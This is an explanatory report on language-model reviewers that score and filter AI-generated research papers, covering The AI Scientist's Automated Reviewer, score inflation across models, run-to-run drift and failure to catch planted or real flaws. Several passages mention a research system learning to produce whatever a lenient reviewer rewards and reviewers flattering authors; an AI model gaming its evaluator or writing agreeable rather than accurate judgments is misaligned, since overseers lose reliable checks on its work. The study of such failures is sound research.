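# AI reviewers that pass weak or flawed AI-generated research

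## How are AI reviewers used to filter AI-generated research?

AI research systems are software built on large language models that, with little human help, propose an idea, write and run the code for an experiment, and write up the result as a paper. They produce papers faster than people can read them, so developers and conference organisers have begun to use AI reviewers, which are language models instructed to judge a paper and return comments, a score or a verdict. An AI reviewer acts as a filter when its output determines which results people keep, publish, reward or build on.

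AI reviewers have two faults that matter when they filter research. Leniency means giving papers higher scores, or accepting them more often, than their quality warrants. Methodological blindness means failing to notice or act on a flaw in a study's method or argument. Much of the evidence on both comes from machine learning, where experiments run entirely on a computer and where one large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), publishes its rejections as well as acceptances.

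### From idea to finished paper

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university collaborators, goes through the whole sequence. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described it in *Nature*. A longer version of the article, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), gives the prompts and settings.

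A user names a subfield of machine learning, and a language model proposes research ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experiment plan. The system then searches the academic literature and drops any idea that is too similar to published work.

Next, the system runs experiments. The version that starts without human-written code gets a prototype to run, tunes its settings, carries out the main research plan, and then runs ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time to see what each contributes). In each stage, it searches over many attempts, each consisting of a plan, code, results and plots. If the code crashes, the system labels the attempt buggy and may try to repair it later. A model that reads images can also label an attempt buggy if a plot lacks a legend or is misleading. The system keeps notes in an experimental journal, and a language model later turns a summary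 of that journal into a paper in conference format. One paper takes from several hours to about 15 hours.

Most of what the system produces is discarded. For one of the three papers that the team sent to a conference workshop, the system generated 136 ideas, 16 experimental attempts and 6 write-ups, and people kept one of each. An AI reviewer is meant to make these selections without people.

### Three places for the filter

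The AI Scientist uses language models to filter its own experiments. At the end of each experimental stage, a model compares the attempts, picks one to seed the next stage and discards the rest. Within a stage, OpenAI's GPT-4o chooses which working attempts to extend based on their performance figures, their training behaviour and how their plots look. Both steps discard experimental attempts rather than finished papers.

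Reviews of whole papers can also be fed back into the system that wrote them. As first described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), that system could add the review scores of finished papers to the archive from which the model drew its next ideas. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a tighter loop: an AI reviewer comments on a paper, the system revises it, and the reviewer scores the new version, through five revisions. The paper notes that a better paper-writing system does not make this loop reliable if the reviewer keeps rewarding the wrong changes.

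Few systems have anything firmer than a model's opinion in that position. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, coded 24 runnable research systems and classed nine as closing the loop on their own. The only one with an externally validated check inside its loop predates language-model agents. (Their two coders agreed less often about autonomy than about whether a system's code was public, so the count is rough.)

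Developers also use the scores to judge their own progress. Lu and colleagues report that The AI Scientist's papers improve with newer underlying language models, and they measure this improvement by their own AI reviewer's scores.

The second place AI reviewers are used is at a gate, such as a conference, journal or preprint server. AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, in under a day and for less than a dollar a paper. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, and each paper also had at least two human reviews. Of the human reviewers and chairs who answered a survey, only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their view of the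 paper. *AiraXiv* (2026), an open platform for papers by people and by AI systems, likewise treats AI reviews as feedback to authors and not as a decision. *aiXiv* (2025) automates more of the process, with AI agents that write, review and refine the papers on the platform. A laboratory could also use an AI reviewer to screen results before building on them, but published accounts of an AI reviewer deciding alone at any serious gate are hard to find.

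AI reviewers can also act as filters in a third place, during training. In reinforcement learning, a scorer gives each of a model's outputs a number, and the training procedure shifts the model towards outputs that score higher. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI agents for research tasks, distinguishes rewards that follow a fixed rule, such as an exact match with a known answer, from rewards that a second language model assigns under a rubric, with criteria like accuracy, completeness, citation quality and clarity. A research paper has no answer key, so anyone training a system to write better papers is likely to use a rubric. The survey does not cover paper reviewers as such, but an AI reviewer could serve as the scorer, and the system would then learn to produce whatever that reviewer rewards.

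### The Automated Reviewer, step by step

The Automated Reviewer is the component of The AI Scientist that judges finished papers. Its input is raw text extracted from the paper's PDF. It does not search the literature or receive the run logs, which record what the system did, including experiments it left out of the paper.

The text goes to o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, with the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, as a rubric. The model fills in a form with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and limitations. It then scores soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10 and a confidence rating, and decides whether to accept or reject the paper.

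It does this five times with the same prompt, so the reviews differ only because language models generate text with some randomness. In a final call, the same model acts as area chair, the senior academic who weighs the reviews at a conference, and writes a consensus meta-review that gives the verdict.

Combining five reviews from o4-mini removes some noise but not the biases the model brings to every paper, so it is not equivalent to using five different reviewers. Results from Yamada and colleagues are consistent with this. When they went from one review to five, the share of ICLR's accepted papers that the AI reviewer rejected fell from 15% to 9%, while the share of ICLR's rejected papers that it accepted fell only from 45% to 42%. Both changes are small relative to the error margins.

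An AI reviewer's verdicts depend heavily on its threshold for accepting a paper. In the 2024 version, the team set the threshold for GPT-4o at an overall score of 6, a "weak accept" on the NeurIPS form. They had to set it at 8 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet because that model's scores were persistently too high. The 2026 version takes its verdict from the meta-review, and there the wording of the prompt affects how strict the reviewer is. Yamada and colleagues separately tested an instruction to accept when uncertain and an instruction to reject when uncertain. With o4-mini, the first raised the share of ICLR-rejected papers that got through from 45% to 88%. The second lowered it to 18% but raised the share of accepted papers turned away from 15% to 41%.

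The team saw no meaningful improvement in either and kept the neutral prompt. They were right about overall agreement with ICLR, which was almost the same for the neutral and rejecting prompts, but the two differ greatly as filters against weak papers. The 2024 prompt told the model to reject when unsure, and the 2026 prompt leaves that out.

### How well it matches ICLR

To validate the reviewer, Lu and colleagues measured how often it reproduced ICLR's decisions. One set held 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions may have been in o4-mini's training data. A second set came from 2025, after the training data ended. For a human comparison, they used a NeurIPS 2021 experiment in which two independent committees judged the same submissions. They scored one committee's decisions against the other's, which they treated as correct.

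| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Rejected papers that it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

A reviewer that rejects every paper can still score high on plain accuracy, because large conferences reject most submissions. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of the conference's accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of its rejected papers that the reviewer also rejects. For 2025, these shares are 83% and 48%, so balanced accuracy is about 0.66, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

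The F1 score combines the share of the reviewer's acceptances that the conference also accepted (P) with the share of the conference's acceptances that the reviewer also accepted (R), as 2PR/(P + R). It does not count correct rejections, and it rises with the proportion of accepted papers in the sample. About 44% of the 2025 sample were accepted papers, so a reviewer that accepted every paper in the sample would score 2 × 0.44 / 1.44, or 0.61, which is higher than the human committee's 0.49. The finding that the Automated Reviewer outperforms people on F1 should therefore carry very little weight. Yamada and colleagues themselves name the different mix of papers as a possible explanation.

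The result on balanced accuracy is more reliable. Balanced accuracy fell only from 0.69 to 0.66 after the cutoff, so memory of past decisions can explain little of it. But the Automated Reviewer and the human committee made opposite errors, even though their averages were equal. The human committee erred mainly by rejecting papers that the other committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer erred by accepting about half of the papers that ICLR rejected in 2025. Yamada and colleagues call the two false positive rates comparable, but by their own figures the Automated Reviewer's is three times the human committee's.

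For all of these numbers, the AI reviewer may have had an easier job than a real reviewer would, because the accepted papers in the data were final versions revised after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions. The numbers are also all for o4-mini, which is well over a year old as of October 2026.

### Two faults in one paper

An invented example helps distinguish leniency from methodological blindness, which are easily confused. Suppose an AI research system writes a paper about a new way to train image classifiers that raises accuracy on one small dataset from 91.0% to 91.3%. According to the methods section, the system chose the method's settings by trying twenty values on the test set, which should stay untouched until the final measurement. With twenty tries, a gain of 0.3 points may be luck. Even if the paper is well written, it is unsound because its evidence does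 not support its main claim.

A lenient reviewer correctly notes that a paper's gain is tiny and its dataset small, but still gives it 8 out of 10, which is too high.

An AI reviewer that misses methodological flaws may still score papers harshly. For example, it might give a paper with a flawed test set a 3 for lack of novelty and never mention the test set. The low score happens to be right, but if the system that wrote the paper responds by presenting the idea more boldly, the next version may well pass with the same flaw.

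A stricter threshold would stop the lenient reviewer from accepting this paper, but it wouldn't help the reviewer that misses flaws tell unsound papers from sound ones. Some reviewers show both faults, listing the problem with the test set among the weaknesses and recommending acceptance anyway.

### What to test a reviewer against

Researchers have used four yardsticks, and a good result on one says little about the others.

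The easiest way to test AI reviewers is to compare their verdicts with human decisions, since ICLR has published thousands of them. Like the Automated Reviewer, *ReviewerToo* (2025) was tested this way, and it reports close to 70% accuracy for single AI reviewers. *AI-Researcher* (2025) used 32 pairs of papers, one accepted and one rejected, and its six AI evaluators picked the accepted paper in 66% to 91% of the pairs. For a more detailed comparison, 45 scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) judged whether individual points in reviews of Nature-family papers were correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. The benchmark built on their judgements also counts how many of the human reviewers' good points an AI reviewer raises, but this count doesn't penalize an AI reviewer for missing a fault that every human reviewer also missed.

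Experimenters can test an AI reviewer by planting flaws in a paper and checking whether it notices them. Biswas and colleagues introduced weaknesses into the story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance of published papers, and found that the AAAI system caught substantially more of them than a model that was simply asked for a review. The method's main strength is that the experimenter knows exactly what is wrong, but an artificial error may be easier to notice than one a researcher made in good faith.

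Documented errors are those that have led authors or journals to correct or retract a paper. They are real, but they skew towards the kinds of error people were able to find, and the retraction notice may have been in a model's training data.

The most direct test compares a paper's claims with records of how the work was done, such as its code and run logs. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code for one of The AI Scientist's papers, they found that about 57% of its test data also appeared in its training data. These records are often incomplete. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces that a rerun requires.

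Agreement with human decisions is the most convenient of these measures, but the least informative about unsound work. Conferences reject sound papers for being dull, unclear or off topic, and they accept some unsound ones. An AI reviewer that copied a committee perfectly would reach a balanced accuracy of 1.0 and pass every unsound paper that the committee had passed. If it rejected an accepted paper because of a flaw the committee had missed, the test would count that as a mistake. Committee decisions are also inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, one rejected 107 of the 206 that the other accepted.

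The result may also not carry over to AI-generated research. People wrote the overwhelming majority of ICLR's papers, and in human-written papers, clear writing and a full set of experiments probably go along with careful work to some degree. A reviewer could match many decisions by relying on these signs alone. But an AI research system can produce clear writing and a full set of experiments without doing careful work.

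### Counting hits and misses

Measuring how well the filter separates sound papers from unsound ones requires different counts. Suppose that, in a hypothetical set of 1,000 papers, 400 are unsound and each of those has one serious error. Suppose also that every flag on an unsound paper points to that error, and that the filter rejects every paper the reviewer flags.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
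|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound papers | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Sound papers | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real flaws that the reviewer flags (240 of 400, or 60%). Precision is the share of its flags that identify real flaws (240 of 300, or 80%). The false pass rate is the share of unsound papers that the filter lets through (160 of 400, or 40%). The base rate is the share of arriving papers that are sound (600 of 1,000, or 60%).

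The detection rate and false pass rate add up to 100% here only because the reviewer rejects every paper it flags. If it flagged the same 240 papers but recommended accepting 140 of them, the detection rate would stay at 60% and the false pass rate would rise to 75%. The 52% in the ICLR comparison is the share of *rejected* papers that got through, whatever the reason for their rejection, so it is not a false pass rate in this sense.

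Someone who builds on papers that have passed also needs to know what share of them are unsound. In the table, that share is 160 of 700, or 23%. It depends on how many of the submitted papers are sound as well as on the reviewer. If only 200 of the 1,000 papers had been sound, a reviewer with the same error rates would have passed 180 sound papers and 320 unsound ones, raising the share to 64%.

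## Do AI reviewers score papers too generously?

Many AI reviewers score papers too generously, often by two or three points on a ten-point scale, but several models released in 2026 are stricter than human reviewers. The evidence comes from studies in which AI and human reviewers scored the same conference papers.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions. GPT-5.1's scores averaged 7.3 out of 10 and Claude's 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. The two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.49 but with the human scores at only 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

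Human scores are only a stand-in for quality, so this gap could also mean that human reviewers are too harsh. But the prompt defined a 6 as marginally above the acceptance threshold and an 8 as a good paper to accept. GPT-5.1 therefore rated the average submission as better than borderline, at a conference that rejects most submissions.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher scores from two models that anyone can download. The study used 50 ICLR 2026 submissions in the versions that human reviewers had read, before revision. Human scores again averaged 4.3, while GPT-5 averaged 6.8, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL both averaged 7.9. The models' written reviews were also more favorable. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "suitable for publication" appeared in 47 of Llama's 50 reviews, compared with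 44 of 192 human reviews, though the prompt had not asked Llama for a recommendation.

### A shifted scale and a flat one

An inflated average does not by itself make a reviewer useless as a filter. Suppose that people give four papers scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and that a conference wants to accept the best two. Three invented AI reviewers score the same papers:

| Human score | Shifted reviewer | Compressed reviewer | Flat reviewer |
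|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The shifted reviewer adds two points to every score, so if the conference raises its threshold from 6 to 8, it accepts the same two papers as before. The compressed reviewer also keeps the papers in order, so a threshold of 7.5 works, but only if its scores are precise. If the form allows only whole numbers, or if the score moves by half a point each time the model runs, some of that order is lost. The flat reviewer has lost all discrimination, meaning the ability to tell better papers from worse ones, so the conference would accept every paper at a threshold of 8 and none at 9.

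Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inflates scores by a roughly constant amount. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave it 200 accepted and 100 rejected ICLR 2026 papers. Its median score was 8 for the accepted papers and 6 for the rejected ones, compared with human medians of 6 and 4. Raising the acceptance threshold by two points would remove most of the inflation, though 16 of the rejected papers also got an 8. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same medians as the human reviewers in that study.

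Llama 4 Scout barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. In the data from Fichtl and colleagues, it gave the accepted papers an average score of 8.00 and the rejected ones 8.03. Qwen3-VL did little better, with averages of 7.95 and 7.86. With scores this close, no acceptance threshold would separate the two groups well.

GPT-5 is harder to judge. On average, it scored accepted papers 0.87 points higher than rejected ones, compared with 1.53 points for people. Fichtl and colleagues describe this as roughly half of the human gap, but a gap in raw points is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary within each group. The table below therefore divides each gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, pooled over the two groups. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

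| Scores | Accepted (21 papers) | Rejected (29 papers) | Gap | Spread within groups | Gap divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, averaged per paper | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, one review per paper | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.9 |

GPT-5 still looks clearly worse on this measure, but each human figure averages about 3.8 reviews, which cancels much of the disagreement between reviewers, while each GPT-5 figure is a single review. Individual human scores had a standard deviation of 1.9, about twice GPT-5's, and about 1.7 within each group of accepted or rejected papers. The 1.53-point gap between the groups is therefore about 0.9 standard deviations for one human review, the same as for one GPT-5 review. The estimate is rough because it uses only 50 papers, but GPT-5's smaller raw gap is not evidence that it ranks papers worse than a human reviewer does. Its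 scores also correlated at 0.62 with the average human score for each paper, compared with −0.01 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

That 0.62 is much higher than the 0.15 that Baumann and colleagues report for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Samples of 50 and 60 papers leave wide error margins, roughly 0.4 to 0.8 for the higher figure and −0.1 to 0.4 for the lower one, but chance could explain only part of the difference. The prompts also differed. Fichtl and colleagues gave the model ICLR's reviewing materials and had it fill in the review form one field at a time, which may have raised their figure.

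### Do the scores predict acceptance?

A larger test uses reviews submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference collected 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers, and a detector from the company Pangram labelled 15,899 of the reviews (21%) as AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues took the 8,015 papers with at least one AI review and one human review, and compared how well the average AI score and the average human score predicted the final decision.

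They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it measures how well they separate accepted papers from rejected ones, not whether they are too high. Adding three points to every score would leave it unchanged.

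AI scores predicted which papers would be accepted, but less well than human scores did (AUC of 0.710 versus 0.822).

However, the comparison favours people in two ways. First, area chairs read the human scores before deciding, so those scores partly cause the outcome they are supposed to predict. Chairs had the AI reviews too, but may have discounted any they recognised as machine-written. Second, there were more human scores to average. Papers had just under four reviews each, about a fifth of them AI-generated, so a typical paper in the comparison probably had one or two AI reviews and two or three human ones. It is also unclear whose judgement the AI scores represent, because a reviewer can have a model write the text and then choose the score personally.

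*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), a single-author preprint from November, avoids the first two problems. Guo had AI models review ICLR 2027 submissions after the human reviews had appeared but before any decisions. Each paper had three human reviews. Guo set one aside at random, averaged the other two, and tested whether the AI reviewer or the held-out human reviewer ranked the papers more like that average did. This compares one AI review with one human review and doesn't use decisions. The AI rankings were based on the model's estimate of each paper's percentile among all submissions.

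| AI reviewer | Papers | Correlation, AI reviewer | Correlation, single human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

All three AI reviewers did better than the single human, but the 95% intervals for the differences just include zero. The result does not support the idea that one human reviewer ranks papers better than a current model. The human figures are also low. Across all 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions with three public reviews, one reviewer's score correlated with the average of the other two at only 0.20. A weak correlation between AI and human scores, like the 0.15 above, may therefore be due as much to noise in the human scores as to the AI reviewer.

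Whether these rankings predict acceptance is a separate question. ICLR announces its decisions on 16 December 2026, and Guo fixed the analysis plans in advance.

### Newer models are often harsher

Older models were much more uniformly lenient. In *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested five models of the GPT-4o generation on 1,683 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. They used human review scores to sort the papers into good, borderline and weak. The models assessed all three groups about as positively, and overrated borderline and weak papers in particular. Their criticism also varied little with paper quality. Human reviewers mentioned 50% more scientific concepts in the weaknesses section for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o mentioned 5.7% more.

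By the spring of 2026, whether AI reviewers scored papers more generously than humans depended on the model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences. Meta's older Llama-3.3-70B scored NeurIPS 2022 papers 2.43 points above the human average. GPT-5.4 scored ICLR 2025 papers 0.54 points below the human average, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored below it at all three conferences.

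Scores can change abruptly from one version of a model to the next. ICLR 2027 uses a four-point scale on which 3 and 4 favour acceptance. In a sample of 24 submissions, Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave a 3 or 4 to 82% of the papers. Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for 12%, and human reviewers for 31%. OpenAI's models ranged from 0% to 29%. On a larger random sample of 183 submissions, the share fell from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5, and no paper moved the other way. Google's models showed a similar drop on 60 random submissions, from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

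Most of the change between the two Opus versions is in how high they score papers overall. On a separate set of 57 papers, the shares they favoured differed by 44 percentage points, but their percentile estimates correlated at 0.73. A conference that had set its threshold using Opus 4.6 would need a new one for Opus 5.5, though the ranking would be broadly similar.

A harsh reviewer can be as bad at telling strong papers from weak ones as a lenient reviewer. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each rated 23 of the 24 papers a 2, or "weak rejection". They also gave a 1 or 2 in 34 of 40 reviews of papers that had won awards at major conferences, counting only papers they did not recognise. On a set of ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, their ratings had AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing. When Guo used the same models' percentile estimates instead, the AUCs rose to 0.66 and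 0.72. The percentile estimates captured differences between the papers that were lost when nearly every paper got a 2. Part of the models' apparent failure to distinguish between papers may therefore come from the rating scale, and asking for a finer score would recover some of the lost differences.

How generous an AI reviewer appears also depends on which papers it reviews. Opus 4.6 looked well calibrated on the ICLR 2026 papers used by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez but extremely lenient on ICLR 2027 submissions. Guo found the same contrast within a single setup, where Opus 4.6 favoured only 28% of the ICLR 2026 papers it did not claim to recognise. All five models that reviewed both sets ranked the 2027 papers higher. Opus 4.6 favoured any paper it ranked above about the 42nd percentile, so a modest rise in its estimates led it to favour many more papers.

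### Scoring the same paper twice

A score is of limited use if the same model gives a different one the next time. In October 2026, a University of Auckland team led by Zongrui Yang tested how consistent AI reviewers are by running each model ten times on each of 200 ICLR papers under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. According to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, a news report on the study, GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent model, giving the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. (The headline is wrong, since 56.5% is the share of papers whose scores did not drift.) For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the share with identical scores was in the low thirties.

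Depending on the model, the ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers. One point is small compared with the 2.5 points by which GPT-5's scores exceeded those of human reviewers, but it is about as large as the 0.87-point gap between accepted and rejected papers in GPT-5's scores. The comparison is loose because the models are different, but it suggests that if an AI reviewer scores a paper near the acceptance threshold only once, the outcome may depend partly on luck.

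To measure how this affects verdicts, Guo ran four models a second time on the 24-paper sample. The verdict switched between rejection and acceptance for one paper with Opus 4.6, one with Opus 5.5, three with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and five with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Stability alone should not count for much, though, because a reviewer that gives every paper an 8 is perfectly stable. Some of the stability in these tests may come from models that use only two or three points of the scale.

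### Why are some reviewers lenient?

Common explanations for leniency are the wording of the prompt, a scientific literature made up mostly of positive results, and training that rewards models for pleasing their users.

In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) varied only the prompt while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions. With a standard prompt, its scores averaged 1.46 points above the human ones. Guidance written for area chairs, which stressed selectivity and told the model to choose the lower rating when undecided, cut the excess to 0.20 points. But the correlation between the model's ranking and the human ranking rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. A harsher prompt, which gave the model past score patterns and told it to lower its first rating by about a point, cut the excess to 0.05 points but also lowered the correlation to 0.321.

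A different prompt removed most of DeepSeek's inflation but did not make the model better at telling papers apart. Likewise, the instruction to reject when uncertain made The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer stricter but did not make it agree with ICLR more often.

General appeals to strictness seem to do less than explicit rules for scoring. Baumann and colleagues told their AI reviewers to keep "incredibly high standards", and GPT-5.1 still averaged 7.3. Even an explicit target can fail, as when Guo told the models that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and that roughly the top 30% should get a 3 or 4. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6 rose to 92%. The difference between the two Opus versions mattered more than Guo's changes to the prompt and the software around the model. Across all those changes, no model's share moved by more than 25 percentage points, while the gap between the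 two versions never fell below 43 points on the same sample.

AI reviewers may score papers generously because journals mostly publish successes, so a model trained on published papers may treat a confident success story as normal and not mark it down. This is plausible, but it cannot explain much of the variation between models. Their scores range from well above human scores to somewhat below them, though they were presumably all trained on much the same literature. At most, the literature sets a starting point that later training can change.

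Training to please users is a more likely explanation for those differences, because developers do it in different ways and change it between versions. Part of that training uses people's ratings of a model's answers, and people often prefer agreeable ones. A model trained this way could also write agreeable reviews, encouraging a paper's author as it would a user. None of these score comparisons isolates the effect. That would require reviews from the same model before and after this stage of training, and outsiders rarely have access to both versions.

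Guo found that the change between versions lies at least partly in the critiques they write, not only in how strictly they rate the same criticisms. Guo removed every score and recommendation from the reviews that Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had written of the same 79 papers, then had each version rate both sets of critiques without seeing the papers. Replacing Opus 4.6's critiques with those of Opus 5.5 lowered the share of favourable ratings by 35 percentage points, averaged over the two raters. The same swap between the Gemini versions lowered it by 51 points.

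Tone explains some of this, but less than half. After another model rewrote the Opus critiques in neutral language, 24 of the 35 points remained. The rewritten critiques from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 from Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these lists against the text of 30 papers and judged that 83% of the weaknesses listed by Opus 5.5 and 87% of those listed by Opus 4.6 were supported. A good part of Opus 4.6's leniency therefore came from raising fewer objections.

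## Do AI reviewers notice when a method or an argument is wrong?

AI reviewers often miss flawed methods and arguments, and models from early 2025 barely reacted to them in ordinary reviews. Models seem to find more errors when asked directly for them, and on mathematical proofs a 2026 model found over half of the known errors in a single reading. But asking directly also produces false alarms, and some models report "clear errors" in almost every article they read.

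### One paper in two versions

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) gave AI reviewers the same papers with and without a fault and compared the reviews. A long list of weaknesses alone would not show that a reviewer had noticed the fault, because it might have written the same list about a sound paper. The study appeared in a journal in 2026, but the reviews date from May to July 2025.

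The study describes a paper's argument as a hierarchy in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the paper's main finding. The finding is sound only if every conclusion is sound and the conclusions together are enough to support it. The same rule applies to each conclusion and its results. A paper whose claims go beyond its evidence breaks this rule even if all its measurements are correct. Judging the method takes background knowledge, but a reviewer can check the other links mostly by reading the paper.

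Dycke and Gurevych started with 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, mapped each paper's argument and then introduced up to three flaws, each in a separate copy. It overstated a finding (for instance, by presenting a correlation as a cause), added an unsupported result to a conclusion, or weakened a result without changing the conclusion that depended on it. This produced 391 faulty papers.

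One of the original papers proposes a way to train models for mathematical reasoning and reports that it raises accuracy by 5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. GPT-4o-mini added a made-up result, "an even greater improvement of 7%", to the sentence that reports this gain. No experiment in the paper produced the 7%, so a reviewer who checked the results should ask where the number came from and trust the paper's other claims less.

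There were also 540 harmless variants, with British instead of American spelling, active sentences made passive, a few typos, or tables moved to the end. An AI reviewer's comments change whenever the text does, so a fault counts as having a real effect only if it changes the review more than these harmless edits do.

The study tested 12 AI reviewers. Most were general models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, two DeepSeek models and Microsoft's Phi-4) given either a generic prompt or a conference's guidelines. Two were models trained on peer reviews, and one was a system in which several copies of a model examine different aspects of a paper. For each review, Dycke and Gurevych recorded the number of comments about the research logic, the share of positive statements, and the score.

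The faults had no statistically significant effect on any of the three measures for any of the 12 reviewers. The most responsive reviewer shifted by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, and GPT-4.1 by 0.08. To check that their method could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the fault and gave a lower score. It shifted by 1.7 standard deviations.

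This is good evidence that these reviewers did not react consistently to broken arguments, but it does not show that they never noticed one. The measures would miss a reviewer that mentioned the fault in place of another criticism. The reviews were also noisy. When two versions of a paper differed only in harmless details, GPT-4o-mini's reviews of them shared just over half of their points, and one specially trained reviewer's reviews shared about a quarter.

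Some of the faults may also have been too small to deserve a lower score. One edit changed a claim that a model beat earlier speech models into a claim that it beat all existing models, and a busy human reviewer might let that pass too. Three researchers checked a sample and judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they agreed only weakly on that question. They saw the edits highlighted, so their verdicts do not show how often a human reviewer would have caught the edits.

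### Asking directly for errors

In three other tests, a model has to list the errors in a paper instead of filling out a review form. The tests differ in where the errors come from and in what counts as finding one.

For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in 713 copies of papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 listed a paper's main claims, then rewrote one or more passages so that one of the claims no longer held. To keep only hard errors, the team had a fresh copy of the same model search for each error and discarded those it found. After this and other filters, 32% of Gemini's errors and 5% of GPT-5's remained.

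Each model could return up to ten passages, with the most serious first. A model scored a hit if any passage overlapped with the damaged text, whether or not the model explained what was wrong. GPT-5 did best, with a hit rate of 39.1%, which fell to 9.0% when only its first passage counted.

GPT-5 leads partly because it returned longer lists, typically nine passages to Gemini 2.5 Pro's four. When only the first three passages counted, all five models scored between 12.6% and 19.2%. However, the filter made the test harder for GPT-5, because it had already missed more than a third of the errors once. It found 44.0% of the errors that Gemini had planted but only 30.9% of the errors it had planted itself.

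*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a collection of 91 real errors in 83 papers from ten fields. It includes only errors that the papers' own authors acknowledged, either by withdrawing the paper or in reply to a comment on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published work. A model was credited with finding an error only if it named the right place in the paper and a second model classified its description as matching the known error.

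OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, found 21.1% of the listed errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with 10.1%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick found under 1%. Only 6.1% of the errors o3 reported were on the list.

The 6.1% could be too low, since a model gets no credit for a real error that nobody had listed. Experts therefore went through the reports of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a few mathematics and materials science papers. They found only one real error missing from the list, a wrong unit. Other reports were misreadings. In a chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between an optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the 0.2 M used in the experiments, but the first number describes the final mixture and the second describes the acid before mixing. In a mathematics paper that its authors had withdrawn because of a gap in two proofs, both models criticised only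 the one section that the gap did not affect.

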